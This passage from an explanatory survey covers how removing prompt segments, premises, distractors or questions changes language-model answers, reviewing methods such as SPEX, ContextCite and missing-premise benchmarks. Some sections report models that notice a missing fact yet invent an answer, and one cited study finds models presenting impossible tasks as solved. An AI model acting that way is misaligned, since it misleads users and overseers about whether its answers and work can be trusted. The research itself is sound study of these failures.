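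The same failure appears when the removable parts are AI agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives every agent in a team an identical clone. Removing any one agent then has no effect because its clone still does the work, so a test that removes one agent at a time measures every agent's contribution as zero.

### Finding interactions among many segments

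Deleting segments in pairs would show when two segments repeat each other, but not when three do. Fifty segments form 19,600 triples, so testing every possible group soon becomes impractical.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the important groups without testing each one. They write the model's output as a sum with one term for every possible group of segments:

*f*(*m*) = Σₖ (−1)^⟨*m*,*k*⟩ *F*(*k*)

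Here *m* records which segments are present, *k* identifies a group, ⟨*m*,*k*⟩ is the number of the group's members that are present, and *F*(*k*) is the size of the group's term. There are 2ⁿ terms for *n* segments, but the method assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero. It chooses which segments to mask in each run using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy line. Each large term produces its own pattern of pluses and minuses across the runs, which a decoding algorithm uses to identify the group. This lets the method handle about 1,000 segments.

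In one test, the prompt contained 128 sentences from Wikipedia articles, and people had marked the three needed to answer the question. The strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was between exactly those three sentences. Another test used a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. In 92.1% of cases, GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement that you should not pull it. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of the word "trolley". SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". This interaction, which separate word scores don't reveal, fits the suspicion that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle.

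SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find five-way interactions among 100 segments. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses the fact that when a large group has a strong interaction, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. On average, over 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from a strong interaction were also among the strongest. Decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, so the method masks random sets of segments, fits a collection of trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. Its predictions of the model's output under new masks were about 15% to 25% better than those of methods that give each segment a separate score.

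Both methods depend on only a few interactions being important. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that interactions in language models are highly sparse, but Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when they are not.

The computation required is a bigger obstacle for reasoning models. ProxySPEX's experiments used between 2*n* log₂ *n* and 8*n* log₂ *n* masked prompts, or about 560 to 2,260 for 50 segments. When the models wrote text, both papers scored the probability of the original output. This measures a fixed-response effect and takes one forward pass per mask. Measuring the fresh-reasoning effect with ten runs per mask would take roughly 5,600 to 22,600 complete runs for a single 50-segment prompt.

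### What to put in the gap

Experimenters can remove "Today is Sunday" in several ways, and the choice affects the result.

| Method | What the model receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The prompt without that line | Other lines may refer to the missing one |
| Placeholder | "[removed]" where the line was | The model may reason about what is missing |
| Attention masking | The full text, with the line blocked inside the model | It requires access to the model's internals |
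| Plausible alternative | "Today is Monday" | The new line brings in new information |

Deleting part of a prompt usually leaves ordinary English, but it can break a reference. The Sunday rule reads "On Sundays it leaves one hour later", and "it" has nothing to refer to without the line about the 9:00 ferry. Deletion also moves all the later text to earlier positions, and removing a premise can make a problem unanswerable. A placeholder preserves the layout but shows the model that something is missing.

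A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. To remove a line completely, the experimenter has to block attention to it from all later text, including the rest of the prompt. Otherwise the model may still get the line's content through a later line.

Replacing text with a plausible alternative keeps the prompt natural but measures something different from deleting it. In the earlier example, deleting "Today is Sunday" had an effect of only 0.7 because the model sometimes assumed that the Sunday rule must apply. If the line were replaced with "Today is Monday", the model would presumably never answer 10:00, and the effect would be 1.

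Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model's performance. It can delete useful information, or it can "spoof" the model by inserting misleading information. They studied internal components of the small language model GPT-2 rather than text in a prompt. For each component, they searched for the constant value that did the least harm, reasoning that any extra harm from another uninformative value must come from spoofing. For the median component, this best constant caused only 11% as much harm as the common choice of zero, and 18% as much as a value from another randomly chosen input. Most of the apparent importance under those older methods therefore came from spoofing. Replacing "Sunday" with "Monday" in a prompt mixes the same two effects, but nobody can search all possible sentences for the least misleading replacement.

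### Inputs unlike the training data

If covering part of a photograph with a grey square changes a classifier's output, the square may have hidden something important, or the classifier may have mishandled an image unlike anything in its training data. This is the out-of-distribution objection to removal tests.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated the two explanations by retraining. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph with its average colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But classifiers trained from scratch on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, so the original classifier failed mainly because the pictures were unlike those it was trained on. However, retraining shows what a new model can learn from the remaining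 pixels, which need not be what the original model used.

A model's answer can also change too little when text is deleted. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question for as long as the model kept its answer. Questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, shrank to an average of 2.3 words. When a question about what Tesla had spent Astor's money on was cut to the word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People who saw the shortened questions scored 31.72 out of 100, compared with 80.58 for people who saw the full ones. The importance of a word was also unstable. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted.

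Peter Hase and colleagues applied the out-of-distribution objection to tests of feature importance in 2021. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) takes up Hase and colleagues' argument that feature attributions often reflect artefacts of the removal instead of the model's reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan changes a classifier's output from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

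Sridhar and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter language model on medical exam questions, replacing up to 90% of the words with a meaningless string. They measured how much this shifted the overall frequency of each answer, then trained a simple linear correction to the model's output scores. The correction reduced the bias and often worked as well as retraining the model or better, which they take as evidence that the bias is often superficial. But they trained the correction to restore the model's answer to the intact question, so in a deletion test it could remove some of the real effect of the deletion along with the artefact.

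Their results also suggest that the objection applies less to deleting one sentence. The bias grew with the share of the input they removed, and one sentence is usually a small share. Language models also learn from texts of many lengths, so a prompt that lacks a sentence is seldom strange in the way a mostly grey photograph is.

As a check on their masking experiments, Yuan and colleagues masked random lines covering the same area as the evidence, and only 3.7% to 10.1% of the correct answers changed. That is far below the 41% to 56% that failed only when every copy of the fact was hidden, so the masks themselves can't explain the result. Deleting an irrelevant sentence of similar length would be an equivalent check for a prompt.

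### Predicting behaviour without sharing its causes

Some researchers use removal tests to study people rather than the model being tested. They train a model to predict people's choices, then remove one kind of information from its input. If the predictions hardly get worse, they might infer, perhaps wrongly, that the people hardly used that information either. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this inference on simulated participants whose decision rules were known.

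In the main task, each participant chose 200 times among four options with drifting payoffs. In one version, the choices depended only on past payoffs, apart from a small random element. Xie trained several models to predict the next choice from earlier choices and payoffs. Xie then replaced each participant's payoffs with another participant's, left the choices unchanged, and measured how much worse the predictions became.

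| Predictor | Error with the real payoffs | Increase after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The true decision rule | 0.356 | 2.067 |
| Recurrent network | 0.412 | 0.458 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.084 |
| Fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama | 0.392 | 0.194 |

The errors are average negative log-probabilities, and random guessing would give 1.386. Llama predicted almost as well as the true rule, yet the swap affected it less than a tenth as much. A separate copy of Llama given no payoffs still had an error of 0.475, so past choices evidently contain much of the information needed for prediction. Someone who keeps choosing the same option has probably been doing well from it, but Xie doesn't establish whether the models reason this way or merely learn that people tend to repeat their choices.

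Models that predicted better did not always respond more faithfully. In this task, a simple learning rule predicted worse than all three neural models, but its probabilities changed more like those of the true rule after the swap. In a second task, where participants searched a grid for high payoffs, Llama predicted better than the simple rule and also responded more faithfully.

The kind of removal also mattered. In a side experiment, deleting the payoffs hurt the transformer more than twice as much as swapping them, but it hurt Llama less than swapping did. Deletion raised the transformer's error by 0.257 even in the version where payoffs did not influence the choices. That increase can only be an artefact of the edit or of the transformer's own tendencies.

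The result is a warning about surrogate models and forecasters, which imitate the target, but it does not carry over directly to deletion tests on the target itself. Xie removed information from a predictor to learn about the participants it was imitating, whereas a deletion test changes the input of the model being studied. A forecaster might predict sensitivity well from a sentence's length or how often the trace repeats it, even if neither feature affects the target's answer. Deleting a sentence from the forecaster's input and watching its prediction change would then show which features the forecaster uses, not what affects the target's answer.

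Keeping a reasoning trace after deleting a sentence preserves that sentence's influence, which also resembles the fixed-response effect. Xie kept the participants' earlier choices but changed the payoffs that had led to them. The study covers only simulated sequences of choices, and it does not show how large the discrepancy would be for prompts and reasoning traces.

### Deletion as a well-defined intervention

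According to Xie, a small effect shows that a model's performance is insensitive to a particular edit, measured in a particular way. This is enough for many purposes. Someone who asks how a model would have answered without a certain document in its prompt is asking about the shortened prompt itself, which is a possible input. If the model behaves strangely because that prompt is unusual, the measurement should include that behaviour, since a user who sent the prompt would have seen it too.

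Feng and colleagues defend the deletion test for one of their own examples. A passage says where two football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. When they deleted "Broncos" from the question, a person could no longer tell which team it meant, but the model gave the same answer with the same confidence. A deletion test would score the word near zero. They see this as a failure of the model, not the test, because the test correctly shows that the model doesn't need the word.

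The defence requires the experimenter to specify the edit and to limit the conclusion to that edit. If a prompt contains both "Today is Sunday" and "Yesterday was Saturday", a forecaster is right to predict an effect of 0 for deleting either line alone. These predictions don't show that both lines can be deleted together, which would change the departure time in the answer.

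## How answers change when premises, distractors or the question are removed

Most removal experiments delete a fact the answer needs, an irrelevant sentence, or the question itself. They usually count correct answers or how often the model declines to answer, and seldom directly measure counterfactual sensitivity, which is whether the deletion changes the answer. Suppose a model answers 11 to a word problem, and a price it needs is then deleted. The model might invent a price and answer 14, or it might reply that the problem has no solution. Only the second reply is good, but the answer changes in both cases.

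### Removing a fact the answer needs

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) formally define a necessary fact in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. Let *F*(*P*, *Q*) be the set of answers to question *Q* that follow logically from the premises *P*. Premise *p* is necessary if *F*(*P*, *Q*) contains exactly one answer, but *F*(*P* without *p*, *Q*) contains none or several.

Ouyang (2025), in *TreeCut*, generates arithmetic problems that lack such a premise by construction. The program works as follows:

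1. Give each item on a menu a whole-number price between 5 and 15 dollars.
2. Link items in a chain that runs from one stated price to the item in the question, and attach any other items as side branches.
3. To make the problem unanswerable, cut one link of the chain.
4. Turn each remaining link into an equation with small coefficients, and each equation into a sentence.

In one problem, a burger costs 14 dollars, three scrambled eggs cost 4 dollars less than two burgers, and a BLT sandwich costs 13 dollars less than three eggs. The question is the price of the sandwich, so the fact that three pies cost 12 dollars less than three burgers is irrelevant. Two burgers cost 28 dollars, so three eggs cost 24 and the sandwich costs 11. If the program cuts the link between burgers and eggs, the only equation that includes the sandwich has two unknown prices. The links form a tree, so there is no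 other way to find the answer.

Ouyang generated 100 problems per setting and told the models to say if a problem lacked sufficient conditions. o3-mini, from early 2025, reasons at length before answering, while GPT-4o does not.

| Links in the chain | GPT-4o: invented an answer | o3-mini: invented an answer | GPT-4o: solved the intact version | o3-mini: solved the intact version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
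| 2 | 14% | 42% | 99% | 100% |
| 4 | 19% | 23% | 94% | 100% |
| 6 | 45% | 18% | 85% | 100% |
| 8 | 61% | 23% | 84% | 100% |

o3-mini solved every intact problem, so weak arithmetic can't explain why it invented answers when a premise was removed. It did worst on the shortest chains, where the only premise that can be removed is the stated price that starts the chain. Ouyang notes that o3-mini tends to make assumptions there. GPT-4o invented answers most often when the removed premise was near the middle of a long chain.

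Still, o3-mini declined most of the unanswerable problems, though the prompt included an invitation to decline. Fan and colleagues removed one numerical condition from each of 582 grade-school problems in a collection called GSM8K, checked by hand that each problem had become unsolvable, and then tested models on them.

| Model | Declined or asked for the missing fact | Tokens, condition missing | Tokens, condition present |
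|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

The three reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when the condition was missing. In most of the extra text, they repeatedly reread the question and guessed what the user had meant. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem was solvable in 95.5% of its traces, typically around the second step, but declined to answer only about a sixth of the problems.

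These models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the table can't show that training to reason causes the failure. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison, between two reasoning models and the ordinary model each was built from. Its 20 datasets include mathematics and science questions with everything before the final question deleted. Across the whole benchmark, the reasoning versions declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. Giving one of them more tokens to reason with improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left its rate of declining the same or lower. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

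The traces suggest that the models can tell when a fact is missing, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable. They may answer anyway because their training rewarded definite answers. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often models notice that information is missing and how often they decline to answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised the gap in 52.9% of its traces but declined in only 21.1% of its answers. Much of this guessing is a default that a prompt can change. When the model was instructed to check first whether all the necessary information was there, it declined in 65.8% of its answers, though its accuracy on complete problems fell from 97.5% to 94.0%.

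In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models declined unanswerable questions less reliably than people did, even though the prompt warned the models that information might be missing. The human comparison included 83 participants and 24 questions. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning trace to identify what was missing.

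Declining and inventing are not the only possible responses. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, score five:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Silently invents the missing information | 0 |
| States an assumption and answers | 25 |
| Declines | 50 |
| Answers with a formula containing the unknown | 75 |
| Asks for the missing fact | 100 |

On 274 problems with a missing or damaged premise, GPT-5 averaged 20.07 and DeepSeek-R1 6.20. Every response other than silent invention scores at least 25, so DeepSeek-R1 must have silently invented something in at least three quarters of its responses. (GPT-5 was the judge, including of its own answers, but human experts agreed with about 98% of the verdicts they checked on those.)

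One of these problems shows how the original answer can survive. The intact version defines [*n*] as the sum of the factors of any positive integer *n* and asks for 11. The answer is 28, because the factors of 11 add up to 12 and those of 12 add up to 28. The damaged version defines [*n*] only for numbers below 10, so [11] has no meaning, but the model applies the definition anyway and gets the original answer. A removal test would therefore record no effect. The rates of invention in these experiments don't show how often this happens, because they were measured without comparing the invented answers with the original ones.

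A model's response to missing information also depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested four small models on grade-school problems, 150 per condition, with an unsupported statement added to each question. One problem doesn't give the price of Jones's goods. The model said it couldn't determine the total when the added statement was that Jones was born in Ohio, but multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42 when the statement was that he sells each item for $3. Across the models, usable statements lowered the rate of flagging the problem as unanswerable by 8 to 30 percentage points. Madiraju acknowledges that accepting a figure the user supplies is often sensible. This suggests that after a deletion, a model is more likely to report the missing information if nothing left in the prompt can replace it.

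Most of the models above date from 2025 or are small. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), which tests models including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, reports that models can recognise a task as impossible and still present it as solved. However, an impossible task is not quite the same as one that lacks a fact.

### Removing a distractor

Experiments that add distractors (irrelevant sentences) to a prompt also measure how much accuracy removing them would restore, because both comparisons use the same two prompts.

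The early experiments used grade-school mathematics. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems and found that accuracy fell substantially. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that accuracy also fell when they changed the names and numbers in such problems. However, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models on altered problems and found a statistically significant drop in only eight, and the new problems' larger numbers explained part of the drop. The retest did not cover added sentences, but it is a reason not to treat the old figures as a general property of language models.

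Newer experiments still find that distractors lower accuracy. *DAGGER* (2026) added them to mathematics problems in Bangla. Reasoning models' accuracy fell by 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points, while one small ordinary model's fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Deleting the distractors would therefore change at least 14% to 20% of the reasoning models' answers, and probably more, since a wrong answer can also change into a different wrong answer. These distractors were meant to confuse, and models may be easier to confuse in a language with less training data. Ordinary irrelevant text matters less. When Yuan and colleagues hid random lines of documents, at most about a tenth of correct answers changed.

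The most damaging distractors in *DAGGER* gave quantities for people or things related to the one in the question. Likewise, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) identifies the hardest distractors as those that share the question's topic, involve people in overlapping roles and contain numbers of a plausible size. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) finds that the more a distractor resembles the question, the longer models reason and the less accurate they are. Distractor length had no such effect, so the extra reasoning isn't simply due to having more to read.

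When a prompt contains many distractors, removing some of them may restore little accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of hard distractors among easy ones for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. At a context length of 128,000 tokens, the model answered 87.0% of questions correctly with no hard distractors, 72.5% when a tenth of the distractors were hard and 62.0% when all were. More than half of the loss came from the first tenth. Reducing the share from 100% to 40% restored only four points. The accuracies are all multiples of half a point, which would fit a sample of 200 questions, and a four-point difference in a sample that small could be chance. At 4,000 tokens, the entire loss was only 6.5 points.

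A test that removes one part at a time would give each distractor in such a prompt a score close to zero, as it does for each copy of a repeated fact.

### Removing the question

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) removed the question from 1,000 multiple-choice items in each of three benchmarks and asked 12 models to pick from the answer options alone, using any strategy necessary. All 12 scored well above chance. On ARC, a test of grade-school science, GPT-5 chose the right option 55.7% of the time, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. Reasoning before answering significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was included, but in only 15 when it was removed.

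Such results often count as evidence of a shortcut, meaning that the model exploits a flaw in the test. Balepur and colleagues read 180 traces from three models and found some clear cases. In one trace, the model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In another, the model chose a car engine because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model failed to choose it.

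But the traces also included relevant facts, rejections of false statements and attempts to reconstruct the missing question. In ARC traces that included a proposed question, it matched the hidden one in 83% of successes and 9% of failures. This looks like legitimate inference, but Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that memory of the benchmark explains the pattern. No proposed question, however, repeated the original word for word.

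*BenchMarker* (2026) uses this distinction to test questions for shortcuts. It flags a question if models choose the right option without seeing the question *and* the question they infer doesn't match the real one. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which would raise a flag, or because it correctly infers that the question is about recycling, which would not.

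A deletion test can't show whether the model reconstructed the missing question from the answer options or answered without doing so. In both cases the answer stays the same, so the question's importance score is near zero. If the model did reconstruct the question, the options gave it the same information the question would have.

Reading passages can be partly redundant too. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, removed the passages from RACE, a collection of school reading tests. Models lost 43% of their accuracy on average, falling from a mean of about 0.91 to roughly 0.52, which is still twice the guessing rate. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning or set it to the lowest level, so reasoning models at full effort might do better or worse.

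Eltahir and colleagues also deleted correct options. They combined the options for five questions about one passage into a single list, removed two of the correct options and allowed the reply "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash, a 2026 model, still assigned an option to 17% of the questions whose answer was missing. Seven of the eight models with downloadable weights did so for at least 87% of these questions. The effect on a correct original answer is 1 by design, because the model can no longer choose it, so the experiment measures what the model answers instead.

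### What a forecaster could predict without knowing the model

A forecaster that had never encountered the target model could still make a reasonable guess by checking whether the rest of the prompt settles the answer, and predicting a large effect if it doesn't. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) automates this check to produce training data. A program deletes a randomly chosen sentence containing a number, and a language model judges whether the shortened problem is solvable. If it isn't, the sentence is labeled "essential", and otherwise "redundant". Levy and colleagues instead ask an untrained reader how likely the target model is to abandon its answer.

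Removing a premise that a problem logically needs may not change a model's answer, because the model can supply the missing fact itself. Deleting "a week has seven days" makes a problem formally unsolvable but will rarely change the answer. The same is true of deleting a question that the model can reconstruct from the options. Removing a logically irrelevant sentence, however, can change the answer, because the sentence may have been misleading the model. To predict the effect of removing a distractor, a forecaster would do better to consider whether it resembles the question, whether its number appears in the trace's calculations and how many similar distractors would remain.

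A model's mistakes can reverse the predictions. Suppose a model solving the burger problem confuses eggs with pies, which cost 10 dollars each, and so prices the sandwich at 30 − 13 = 17 dollars. Deleting the necessary sentence about eggs now leaves the answer unchanged, while deleting the irrelevant one about pies may well change it. A forecaster could spot the mistake in the transcript, but not from the prompt alone.

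Some of the variation depends on how readily the target model answers questions that it should decline. In Eltahir and colleagues' test with deleted options, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had almost the same accuracy, but they answered 28% and 70% of the unanswerable questions. This difference hardly affects counterfactual sensitivity when the answer is a number, but it matters for true-or-false questions, where a guess often matches the original answer. Suppose two models always answer a true-or-false question correctly until someone deletes a fact it needs. If one model then declines to answer 55.7% of the time, as o1 did in Fan and colleagues' experiment, and otherwise guesses evenly, it keeps its original answer in 22% of runs, and the deleted fact's sensitivity score is 0.78. If the other declines only 16.5% of the time, as DeepSeek-R1 did, and also guesses evenly, it keeps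 its original answer in 42% of runs, and the same fact's score is 0.58.

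## Estimating removal effects from a few ablations or from attention

Two models can respond differently to the same deletion, so a good estimate of its effect needs information about the target model. Testing each removal separately provides that information but takes one or more runs per segment. To reduce the number of runs, some methods delete many segments at once in each of a few dozen runs and estimate the separate effects from the results. Others use numbers the model already computes while writing its reply, mainly its attention weights, which set how much it draws on each earlier token.

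### Fitting a formula to random deletions

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates how the target model responds to removals. The procedure for one response is:

1. Choose a random set of segments to delete, giving each segment an even chance.
2. Compute the probability that the target model would write its original response, word for word, after the shortened prompt.
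3. Convert that probability *p* to its logit, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
4. Repeat the first three steps for, say, 32 random sets.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from which segments are present. Each segment's weight in the formula is its estimated effect.

The logit is easier to predict with a sum than the probability is, because a sum can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

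A small example can be solved by hand. Suppose a prompt asks whether to take an umbrella and contains three removable lines. Line A forecasts rain, line B mentions dark clouds, and line C says that parking is free. The model answers "yes". Four ablations give these results:

| Lines kept | Probability of "yes" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 | 4 |
| A and C | 0.88 | 2 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0 |
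| None | 0.12 | −2 |

The formula is a constant plus the weights of the lines that are present. The last row shows that the constant is −2. The other rows then give *w*_A + *w*_B = 6, *w*_A + *w*_C = 4 and *w*_B + *w*_C = 2, so *w*_A = 4, *w*_B = 2 and *w*_C = 0.

The formula can now predict the probability of the answer for prompts that nobody has run. With all three lines, the predicted logit is 4 and the probability is 0.98. Without the forecast line, the logit is 0 and the probability is 0.50, so the estimated counterfactual sensitivity to that line is (0.98 − 0.50)/0.98, or about 0.49. The estimate is about 0.10 for the clouds line and 0 for the parking line.

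Four runs save nothing here, since testing three lines one at a time also takes four runs, including the original. The savings come with longer prompts. But if a prompt has 98 segments and the experimenter makes only 32 runs, there are more unknown weights than equations, and infinitely many formulas fit the data perfectly. ContextCite chooses between them using LASSO, a form of regression that minimises

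(1/2*n*) Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *b* − *w*·*v*ᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|

where *v*ᵢ records which segments are present in ablation *i*, *y*ᵢ is the logit, *n* is the number of ablations, *b* is the constant and *w* is the list of weights. The first term measures how badly the formula fits. The second penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. The number λ, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues set to 0.01, controls the strength of the penalty.

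LASSO works well only if most true effects are close to zero. To check whether they are, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages and counted how many deletions changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of two or more. The number was often small, even for long texts. In such cases, by a known result in statistics, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to *k* log *d*, where *d* is the number of segments and *k* is the number that matter. Going from 98 segments to 980 would require only about 50% more ablations, as long as *k* stayed the same.

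One example in ContextCite uses 98 sentences from a text about the weather in Antarctica. With 32 ablations, the method found two sentences that were mainly responsible for Llama-3-8B's response. Testing every sentence individually would have taken about three times as many runs. Removing both sentences changed the logit by close to the sum of their separate effects, as the linear formula assumes.

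### How accurate the estimates are

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures of accuracy. The top-*k* log-probability drop tests whether a method finds the most influential segments. The experimenter deletes the *k* segments with the highest scores and calculates

log *p*(response | full prompt) − log *p*(response | prompt without those *k* segments)

A larger drop means the method found more influential segments. In the umbrella example, if the scores are correct, the experimenter deletes the forecast, which lowers the log-probability by 0.67. If a method gave the parking line the highest score, the experimenter would delete that line instead, and the log-probability would not change.

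The linear datamodeling score measures how well segment scores predict the effects of arbitrary deletions. The experimenter draws new random sets of deletions and adds up the scores of the segments that remain after each. This metric is the rank correlation between those sums and the actual probabilities of the response. If we reuse the four rows above, the weights 4, 2 and 0 give sums of 6, 4, 2 and 0, which are in the same order as the probabilities, so the correlation is 1. Segment scores of 1, 2 and 3 would give sums of 3, 4, 5 and 0, and a correlation of only 0.2.

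In the main comparison, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini answered questions about Wikipedia articles, answered questions that combined several documents, and summarised news. There were up to 1,000 examples of each task. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four alternatives:

- Leave-one-out, which deletes each segment separately.
- Average attention, which adds up the attention the response pays to each segment, averaged over all parts of the model.
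- Gradient norm, which measures how sensitive the response is to tiny changes in each segment.
- Semantic similarity, which compares the meaning of each segment with that of the response.

Leave-one-out is by definition the best possible method for finding the single most influential segment, but it takes one run per segment, and the Wikipedia articles averaged 166 sentences. Using more ablations, up to 256, could improve ContextCite further. ContextCite also beat the alternatives in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B.

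ContextCite was less accurate, as measured by linear datamodeling score, when the segments were single words instead of sentences, but it still matched or beat the alternatives. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words, which makes the effects less sparse, and that words depend more on each other than sentences do.

These measures don't quite test how well a method predicts the effect of a single removal. The linear datamodeling score uses only the order of the effects, so a method can get a perfect score while exaggerating every effect tenfold. Its random deletions also remove about half the prompt, and in a prompt with 50 segments they almost never remove just one. The weights therefore describe average effects across heavily shortened prompts. LIME, an older method for explaining classifiers, gives more weight to ablations that stay close to the original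 input. ContextCite weights all ablations equally because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a formula fitted this way was often accurate.

### When a linear sum fails

A linear formula assumes that a segment has the same effect on the logit whatever else is in the prompt. This is false when two lines state the same fact, or when the answer depends on two lines together. Suppose the probability of the answer is 0.95 if the necessary information is present and 0.05 if it isn't. The table compares these true probabilities with the predictions of the best linear formula, fitted to the logits for all four combinations of keeping or removing each line.

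| Lines present | Same fact: true | Same fact: linear | Both needed: true | Both needed: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| One | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

When the lines repeat each other, deleting one doesn't change the answer's probability, but the formula predicts a drop of 0.18. When the answer needs both lines, deleting one lowers the probability by 0.90, but the formula predicts only 0.62. Every line has the same weight, about 2.9, in both situations, so, as with Shapley values, you can't tell from the weights alone which one applies.

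The problem gets worse with more than two lines. If five sentences state the same fact and each ablation deletes a random half of the segments, an experimenter who runs 32 ablations should expect all five to be removed together about once. With ten copies, the experimenter would probably never see the fact disappear. If an answer needs five premises, only about one ablation in 32 keeps them all, which is a serious difficulty for logic and word problems, where the answer often depends on a chain of premises. Deleting a tenth of the segments at a time instead of half would keep all five premises in 59% of ablations, but each ablation would test fewer segments.

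Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the formula to fail when many segments contain the same information. They recommend holding back a few ablations to check its predictions. This check would reveal many failures but might miss this one, because random held-back ablations would also rarely remove every copy of the information.

### Gradients and partial deletion

A gradient measures how much the log-probability of a response would change if the numbers representing a token changed very slightly. One backward pass through the model, which takes longer than a forward pass, gives the gradients for all tokens at once. But deleting a sentence is a large change, and gradients can miss its effect. If a model is nearly certain of its answer, weakening the key sentence a little may barely change the log-probability, even though deleting the sentence would change the answer.

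In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) use the gradient and higher-order terms to estimate the effect of removing each segment. They give each segment a setting from 0, where the model can use it fully, to 1, where the model can't use it at all, and scale down the attention the model pays to it in between. They then calculate how the probability starts to change as the setting moves away from 0, and extrapolate to 1. The gradient gives the exact initial slope for every segment. For the curvature and higher-order terms, they change all the settings together in random directions and estimate each segment's share from the results. They directly test the few segments for which this estimate is likely to be worst.

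Their main result is a guarantee. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition they call stability, then with high probability every estimate has an error of at most about ε. The number of evaluations is on the order of

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

which doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better, except by a constant factor. And because the extrapolation starts from the full prompt, it estimates the effect of removing one segment, not an average over prompts with half their segments missing.

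The experiment accompanying the theorem was small. Llama-3.2-1B read 12 short passages and answered a question about the colour of a heated coating, which one passage stated. Once that passage was set aside and tested directly, as the method prescribes for the most influential segments, the higher-order terms shrank over the four orders measured. But Liaw and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, and note that testing all 12 passages directly might be faster. The experiment measured only fixed-response effects, and stability has not yet been tested for larger models and longer prompts.

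### Learning which attention to trust

Using attention weights takes even less compute, because the model has already calculated them. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which draw on different earlier tokens. Averaging the weights over all the heads worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but quite poorly for Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show why averaging attention across heads can mislead. In one example, a model was asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal, and its response listed three distances. One head attended strongly to those distances in the prompt, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. The average weights all of these heads equally.

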